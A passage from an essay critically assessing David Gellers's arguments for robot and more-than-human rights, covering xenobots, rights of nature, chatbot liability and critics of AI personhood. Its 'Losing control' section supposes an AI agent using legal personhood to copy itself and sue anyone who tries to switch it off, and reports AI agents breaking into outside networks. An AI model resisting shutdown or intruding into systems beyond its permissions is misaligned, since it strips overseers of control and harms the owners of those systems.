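Gellers never reaches a verdict. He warns that the framework and ethic are "menus, not quadratic equations", but he had told GNHRE that the ethic would provide "clear ethical directives". Two people could apply the ethic to Fi-Do and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

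Rights for Fi-Do also seem to add little. The burglar has already wronged the owner, and a court could consider her loneliness when sentencing him. The benefits Gellers lists go to elderly people and live animals. His argument resembles Kant's argument about dogs, which Mamak discusses as another basis for protecting robots. Kant argues that a man who has his dog shot when it can no longer work does not wrong the dog, but damages the kindness he owes other people. Such an argument can justify a law against damaging robots without giving robots claims of their own.

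Pat, a humanoid sex robot, is a better test because its own owner mistreats it. The owner, who has come to love Pat, strikes it across the face on a subway train, and some horrified passengers take it for a person. Gellers considers what the owner and passengers perceive, the public setting, Pat's materials, and whether legal personhood might help strengthen norms against domestic violence. He judges the blow unjust because it displays power over a vulnerable nonhuman. Here at least he reaches a moral conclusion, although calling Pat vulnerable in a morally relevant sense assumes much of what he needs to show.

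### From natural things to manufactured ones

The move from rivers to robots is the weakest step in the argument, but not simply because robots are artificial. Companies are artificial and have legal rights, and Indian law has long treated Hindu idols as legal persons. Gellers uses such examples to argue that the line between natural and artificial things has already broken down. Birhane and van Dijk (2020) take the opposite view in *Robot Rights?*, arguing that robots are not the kind of thing that could have rights because they are artefacts that arise from human life and mediate it. The examples of companies and idols make this view hard to defend for legal rights, but it is more plausible for moral rights.

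Public opinion doesn't divide neatly between natural and artificial entities either. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 survey, about 54% of participants accepted or leaned toward the view that the environment includes at least some persons. The figure was the same for corporations but 33% for sentient AI. The question about AI assumed sentience, which Gellers does not require.

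Ownership is a more serious difficulty. Mamak points out that robots, like pets and farm animals, are someone's property and therefore legal objects, not legal subjects. Gellers replies that the law once treated enslaved people as property, so the boundary between persons and property can move. That is true, but slavery was wrong because enslaved people had a moral status that the law denied, and whether robots have any such status is the point in dispute. Animal welfare law is a more useful precedent, since it restricts what owners may do to animals that remain their property. However, it rests largely on the animals' capacity to suffer, so the argument again depends on a trait that Gellers hoped not to rely on.

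A manufacturer can also design a robot to win people's affection, which nobody did with the Ganges. A company can give a robot dog large eyes and a yelp because they help sell it. If a robot's status depends partly on how it appears to people, the company has considerable control over the evidence for that status. Critics fear that robot rights would end up shielding such companies. Gellers gives weight to the wider context as well as to the owner's feelings, but he has no test for distinguishing a bond worth protecting from a successful product feature.

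Judges extended personhood to rivers when pollution threatened something whole communities relied on, and Gellers himself doubts whether they will be as inventive about technological beings, where the urgency is arguably lower. A river's guardian also has something definite to defend, such as clean water and a steady flow, but it is much less clear what a guardian should want for Fi-Do if its owner grows tired of it and switches it off.

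## More-than-human rights and the objections to them

Since *Rights for Robots*, Gellers has worked less on his framework for deciding individual cases than on its underlying assumption that animals, rivers and some machines belong to the same moral community as humans. He calls ethics or law that includes all of them "more-than-human".

### The exchange with Anna Puzio

Anna Puzio, a philosopher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, shares most of Gellers's commitments. In *Not Relational Enough?* (2024), she criticized even the relational approach for treating humans and robots as separate beings that may later form a bond. She argued that how people perceive and act already depends on animals and tools, so ideas such as autonomy and responsibility should take nonhumans into account from the start.

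That April, Gellers (2024) argued in *Not Ecological Enough* that Puzio had examined separate concepts when she needed a whole ethical system, such as Deep Ecology, which values all of nature for its own sake. He also argued that she had misdescribed earlier work on the relational approach and had failed to explain how a machine's place in the wider environment could bring it into the moral community.

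Puzio (2024), in *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics*, agreed that robot ethics should be ecologically sound but defended her method. She had wanted to test robot ethics from within, and Deep Ecology would have brought in assumptions of its own. She also called the approach in Gellers's book "very vague", since he hadn't shown how to apply it. Coeckelbergh had written that what matters is a robot's properties as they appear to "us". Gellers held that "us" could include nonhumans, and Puzio asked how that would work. Her question is fair, because nobody knows how a robot dog's yelp sounds to a real dog, and some nonhumans, such as rivers, presumably can't hear it.

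The disagreement was evidently friendly, since Gellers, Puzio and Gunkel together published "Dangerous gatekeeping", a two-page commentary, in the journal AI and Society in April 2026. The University of North Florida lists it among Gellers's publications. The title suggests that the commentary objects to attempts to keep certain questions or people out of the debate.

### The xenobot

A xenobot is a clump of frog cells, less than a millimetre across, in a shape a computer designed. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies the design and keeps the versions that do best at a task such as moving. Researchers then build the best shape from stem cells from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. In 2021 they reported that xenobots could swim, heal after damage and behave as a group.

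In *Consider the xenobot*, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj (2026) use the xenobot to argue that intelligent machines can matter morally. Magdalena Hoły-Łuczaj, a philosopher, had already defended moral concern for artefacts. They first made the argument in a conference draft of the same title, as a reply to environmental ethicists, nearly all of whom exclude machines from moral concern.

Environmental ethicists have two main grounds for excluding machines. The first is that machines are not alive. On most accounts a thing deserves moral concern only if it has interests, meaning roughly that things can go better or worse for it. A tree has interests because it can flourish or wither, but a car's rusting is bad for its owner, not for the car. The second ground is that machines are not natural, since people make them for their own purposes. Some also object to the environmental harm, because factories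 consume natural resources to make artefacts that later pollute the planet as litter.

Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj answer by separating whether a machine could deserve moral concern from whether any machine should receive it. For the first question, they adopt the strictest standard they can find, which requires a living individual that pursues biological goals such as maintaining itself or reproducing. They argue that a xenobot comes close enough to meeting this standard that even a strict environmental ethicist should find its interests worth protecting.

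The biology supports their case less than they suggest. Their draft describes replication as clusters of cells breaking off from a young organism, but in the experiment xenobots swept loose stem cells into piles, and some piles grew into new xenobots. The researchers had to put those loose cells in the dish, whereas a bacterium needs much less help to replicate.

There is also some doubt about whether a xenobot is a machine. According to Bioethics Today's *Living robots*, xenobots consist entirely of cells and so are not robots or machines in any traditional sense. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj point out that the robots in Karel Čapek's 1921 play, which popularized the word, were products of chemistry, not metal. But this history doesn't strengthen the case for giving rights to metal robots. The features that make a xenobot a good candidate for rights are the ones it shares with frogs, and AI was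 used only to design it.

They call the xenobot a "most likely" case, a political science term for an example where a theory should succeed if it succeeds anywhere. Success in such a case is weak evidence that the theory holds in harder ones. At most, the xenobot shows that human design doesn't disqualify a living thing from having rights, and many environmental ethicists could accept that and still deny rights to laptops.

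The second ground, naturalness, needs a different reply because humans make xenobots. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj argue against requiring naturalness at all. They begin with philosophers of technology, some of whom already treat robots as possible moral patients and think moral status depends more on our ethical systems than on a list of traits. They then argue that the Anthropocene has erased any clear line between nature and technology, and that hybrids such as artificial coral reefs are both natural and technological.

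The line between natural and artificial can be blurry and still have clear cases on either side. Seedless grapes are a product of human breeding, but people can easily tell a grape from a toaster. The fact that technology is everywhere also doesn't mean we owe it anything. Microplastics are everywhere too, and researchers imagine using xenobots to clean them up.

The remaining argument appeals to Indigenous and non-Western thought. In Shinto, artefacts as well as natural things can have spirits, and a Plains Cree scholar includes machines in the circle of kinship. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj think Western philosophers have no good reason to ignore such views. But they report that responses to the Cree scholar's interpretation from members of other Native tribes range from qualified support to vehement opposition, and that experts on the African philosophy of ubuntu disagree about robots. Consulting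 these traditions therefore adds serious answers but doesn't show which is right.

The two authors ultimately base the xenobot's standing on "being in existence", a criterion that environmental philosophers usually apply to inanimate things. In their view, a xenobot meets it because it is a physical individual that someone can damage or destroy. They concede that it might fail an ordinary test for life, and that it can't yet do any of the useful work that might earn it standing. But they say that once it has standing, we must consider everything about it, including its capacity to move, heal and replicate.

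The argument depends mainly on this step, which would make far too many things morally considerable. If existing as a breakable object is enough, toasters and pieces of gravel qualify too. The authors can reply that whether a thing counts is only the first question. Following the philosopher Benjamin Hale, they distinguish it from what about the thing we must consider and how much weight it gets, and they leave the question of weight aside. They conclude that it is wrong to stop a xenobot from exercising its capacities unless we have a justification. But if the weight can be close to zero, needing the dish for something else may be justification enough. The published subtitle uses "moral status" in place of the draft's narrower "moral considerability", and a claim about moral status has to address weight.

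The argument also implies, oddly, that a xenobot or a toaster counts morally but a chatbot doesn't. The draft draws on Hoły-Łuczaj's earlier theory, which covers only physical artefacts. She held that digital ones have no physical integrity to lose and therefore no morally relevant interests.

### Law that puts other beings first

Gellers applied the same outlook to environmental law in "Nature and the law", which a European law journal published in November 2025. He disagrees there with lawyers who think environmental law is sound and only needs better enforcement. In the conference draft, Gellers (2025) argued that the underlying problem is a legal system that puts individual humans above everything else.

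Gellers sorted rights-of-nature measures by whether they create a legal person or grant rights directly, by who speaks for nature, and by whether they aim at scientific management or at restoring Indigenous authority. Direct rights are far more common, with 260 approved measures against 47 for personhood. He gave approval rates of 79% for direct rights and 76% for personhood, though the counts in his footnote work out at 82% for direct rights. The gap is small either way, and he acknowledged that such figures show only whether a measure is adopted and survives, not whether it has environmental effects such as cleaner rivers.

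His most original suggestions are about finding out what nonhumans need. A court could hold a trial in the forest at issue, or researchers could use AI to decode animal communication. He also recommends "more-than-human design", in which an architect treats the birds and insects on a building site as clients. From what he writes about design, one can infer an objection to "human-centered AI", a phrase that companies and universities use as praise. The objection would be that designers already put people first, so the phrase adds nothing, and using it as praise encourages the habit Gellers wants to break.

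Gellers wants the law to weigh nonhuman interests at least equally with human ones and sometimes to put them first. His example is a 1978 case in which the US Supreme Court stopped a dam in Tennessee to save a small fish, the snail darter. The example suits his opponents better, because the court was enforcing an ordinary statute, the Endangered Species Act, and did not have to give the fish rights. Congress exempted the dam in 1979, and the Tennessee Valley Authority finished it.

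Gellers ends by recommending "radical equality" between humans and other beings. Mamak went slightly beyond the text when he read *Rights for Robots* that way in 2021, but his reading fits Gellers's work much better by 2025.

Two shorter pieces from the same year apply this outlook to particular disputes and books. "Killing Owls Runs Afoul of More-Than-Human Rights" probably criticizes the US government's 2024 plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years to protect the threatened spotted owl, which they are driving out. The case is hard for Gellers's ethic, which calls for both compassion toward each creature and resilience for the whole, because the two may conflict here.

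The other piece, *Morality in a more-than-human world* (2025), is his review in Science of books by the philosopher Jeff Sebo and the anthropologist Webb Keane. He did not seriously disagree with Sebo, whose book he found digestible yet careful, according to the Wikipedia article on *The Moral Circle*. Sebo and Keane both think many animals and artificial entities may deserve much more consideration than they get. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a more critical review of the same books, objects that their arguments point toward radical change but that both settle for modest conclusions, which Gellers does not do, at least about nature.

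### Chatbots and corporate shields

A mother sued Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with its chatbot. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words and that the law on defective products didn't apply because it provided a service. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, accepted neither argument, as the security expert Bruce Schneier recounts in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (2026).

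The company relied on its users' rights and did not need the chatbot to have any, so the ruling changes little for robot rights. Gellers's published arguments suggest he would treat users' rights and chatbots' rights as separate questions. He and Hoły-Łuczaj reject using a single trait, such as sentience, to decide moral status. This suggests that neither a chatbot's claim to have feelings nor proof that it has none would settle its moral status for him.

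Critics of robot rights see the Florida case as part of a pattern. Schneier lists companies that call their AI's output protected speech when someone wants to regulate it, but deny responsibility when it does harm. When a Canadian tribunal heard a complaint about Air Canada's chatbot in 2024, the airline argued that the bot was legally distinct from the company and responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay.

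Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argue that robot rights would make such defences easier. They also think machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. In their view, ethics has to start from the lives of actual people, and because AI already harms many people through surveillance and unfair treatment, the urgent task is to limit machines. They say the nearest legal model for robot rights is corporate rights, which have weakened workers, consumers and voters.

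This is a serious problem for Gellers because he uses companies as a precedent for the legal status of robots, and companies are also the best evidence that legal status can shield the people behind it. A company's owners usually risk only what they invested, so someone the company injures may go uncompensated if it has no money left. A manufacturer could shift blame even more easily onto a robot that had legal duties but no assets.

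Birhane and colleagues name Gunkel in their introduction as a leading advocate of the idea. An earlier paper by Birhane and van Dijk, *Robot Rights?*, dismissed the debate as "First World philosophical musings". Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj reply in their draft that if scholars don't debate our obligations to machines, legislators and corporations will decide them. That is a good reason to have the debate, but it does not address the objection about accountability, and the draft does not reply to the 2024 article.

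Gellers's book contains the basis for a better answer, though this too is an inference. If rights need not come with duties, as he holds, a law could protect a robot from cruelty and still hold its maker liable for everything it does. The risk that Birhane and colleagues describe comes mainly from giving machines duties and property. Protecting robots only from cruelty would avoid most of that risk, but it would make robot rights look much like animal welfare law.

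### Losing control

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) objects to AI personhood on two grounds. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. They first ask whether an AI could deserve rights for its own sake, as humans do. This would require a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good and bad. They think the architecture of current AI makes consciousness unlikely, and that even a conscious system might not qualify, since today's AI often runs as many copies with no single lasting subject to hold the rights.

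Gellers's usual answer to such tests is that nobody can look into another mind. Hoel and Aguirre have a partial response, because engineers can inspect an AI's architecture even if they can't observe its experience. But inspection helps only to the extent that we know which architectures produce consciousness, and neuroscientists still disagree about that.

Their second ground is more troubling for Gellers because it concerns legal status, which he considers easier to settle. They warn that almost any rights for AI would start a slide toward a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* distinguishes a "thin" personhood, which lets companies and rivers own property, make contracts and sue, from the "thick" personhood of citizens, who can also vote. Thin personhood seems riskier for an AI agent than for a river, because the agent could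 use it to earn money, rent computers to run more copies of itself, and sue anyone who tried to switch it off.

Rivers are a poor guide to rights for AI because human guardians exercise a river's rights, and a court can replace those guardians. Current AI agents act for themselves, and not always as their developers want. Schneier notes that an OpenAI model hacked into the network of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a poorly controlled experiment in July 2026. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed many more cases of their agents breaking into outside systems.

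Gellers published all the work described here before Hoel and Aguirre's paper appeared in November 2026, so none of it is a reply to them. One can infer a partial answer from the xenobot draft, where he and Hoły-Łuczaj suggest that a threat to humans or natural beings could justify stopping a xenobot. He could also insist on human guardians for machines, much as Hoel and Aguirre recommend that a natural person control every AI system. But both replies put humans back in charge, which is hard to reconcile with "radical equality", a phrase Gellers wrote about nature. If machines belong to the same community, he needs to explain why that equality shouldn't extend to them, or accept that an AI's interests may sometimes outweigh ours.

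Legal personhood is also useful to people whose aims Gellers might not share. In his TEDxJacksonville talk, he presented each expansion of rights as a step toward inclusion. According to Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026), a coalition of Indigenous tribes granted legal personhood to the Colorado River in the same week that Puerto Rico's governor granted it to zygotes, which could criminalize some abortions.

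Some American legislators already treat legal personhood for rivers and machines as a single issue and reject it for both. Idaho's 2022 law against AI personhood also denies personhood to animals and parts of the environment, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a California Law Review article. Utah passed a similar law in 2024 that also covers land, plants and the weather. If fear of AI persuades more states to copy these laws, rivers could lose rights as a result.
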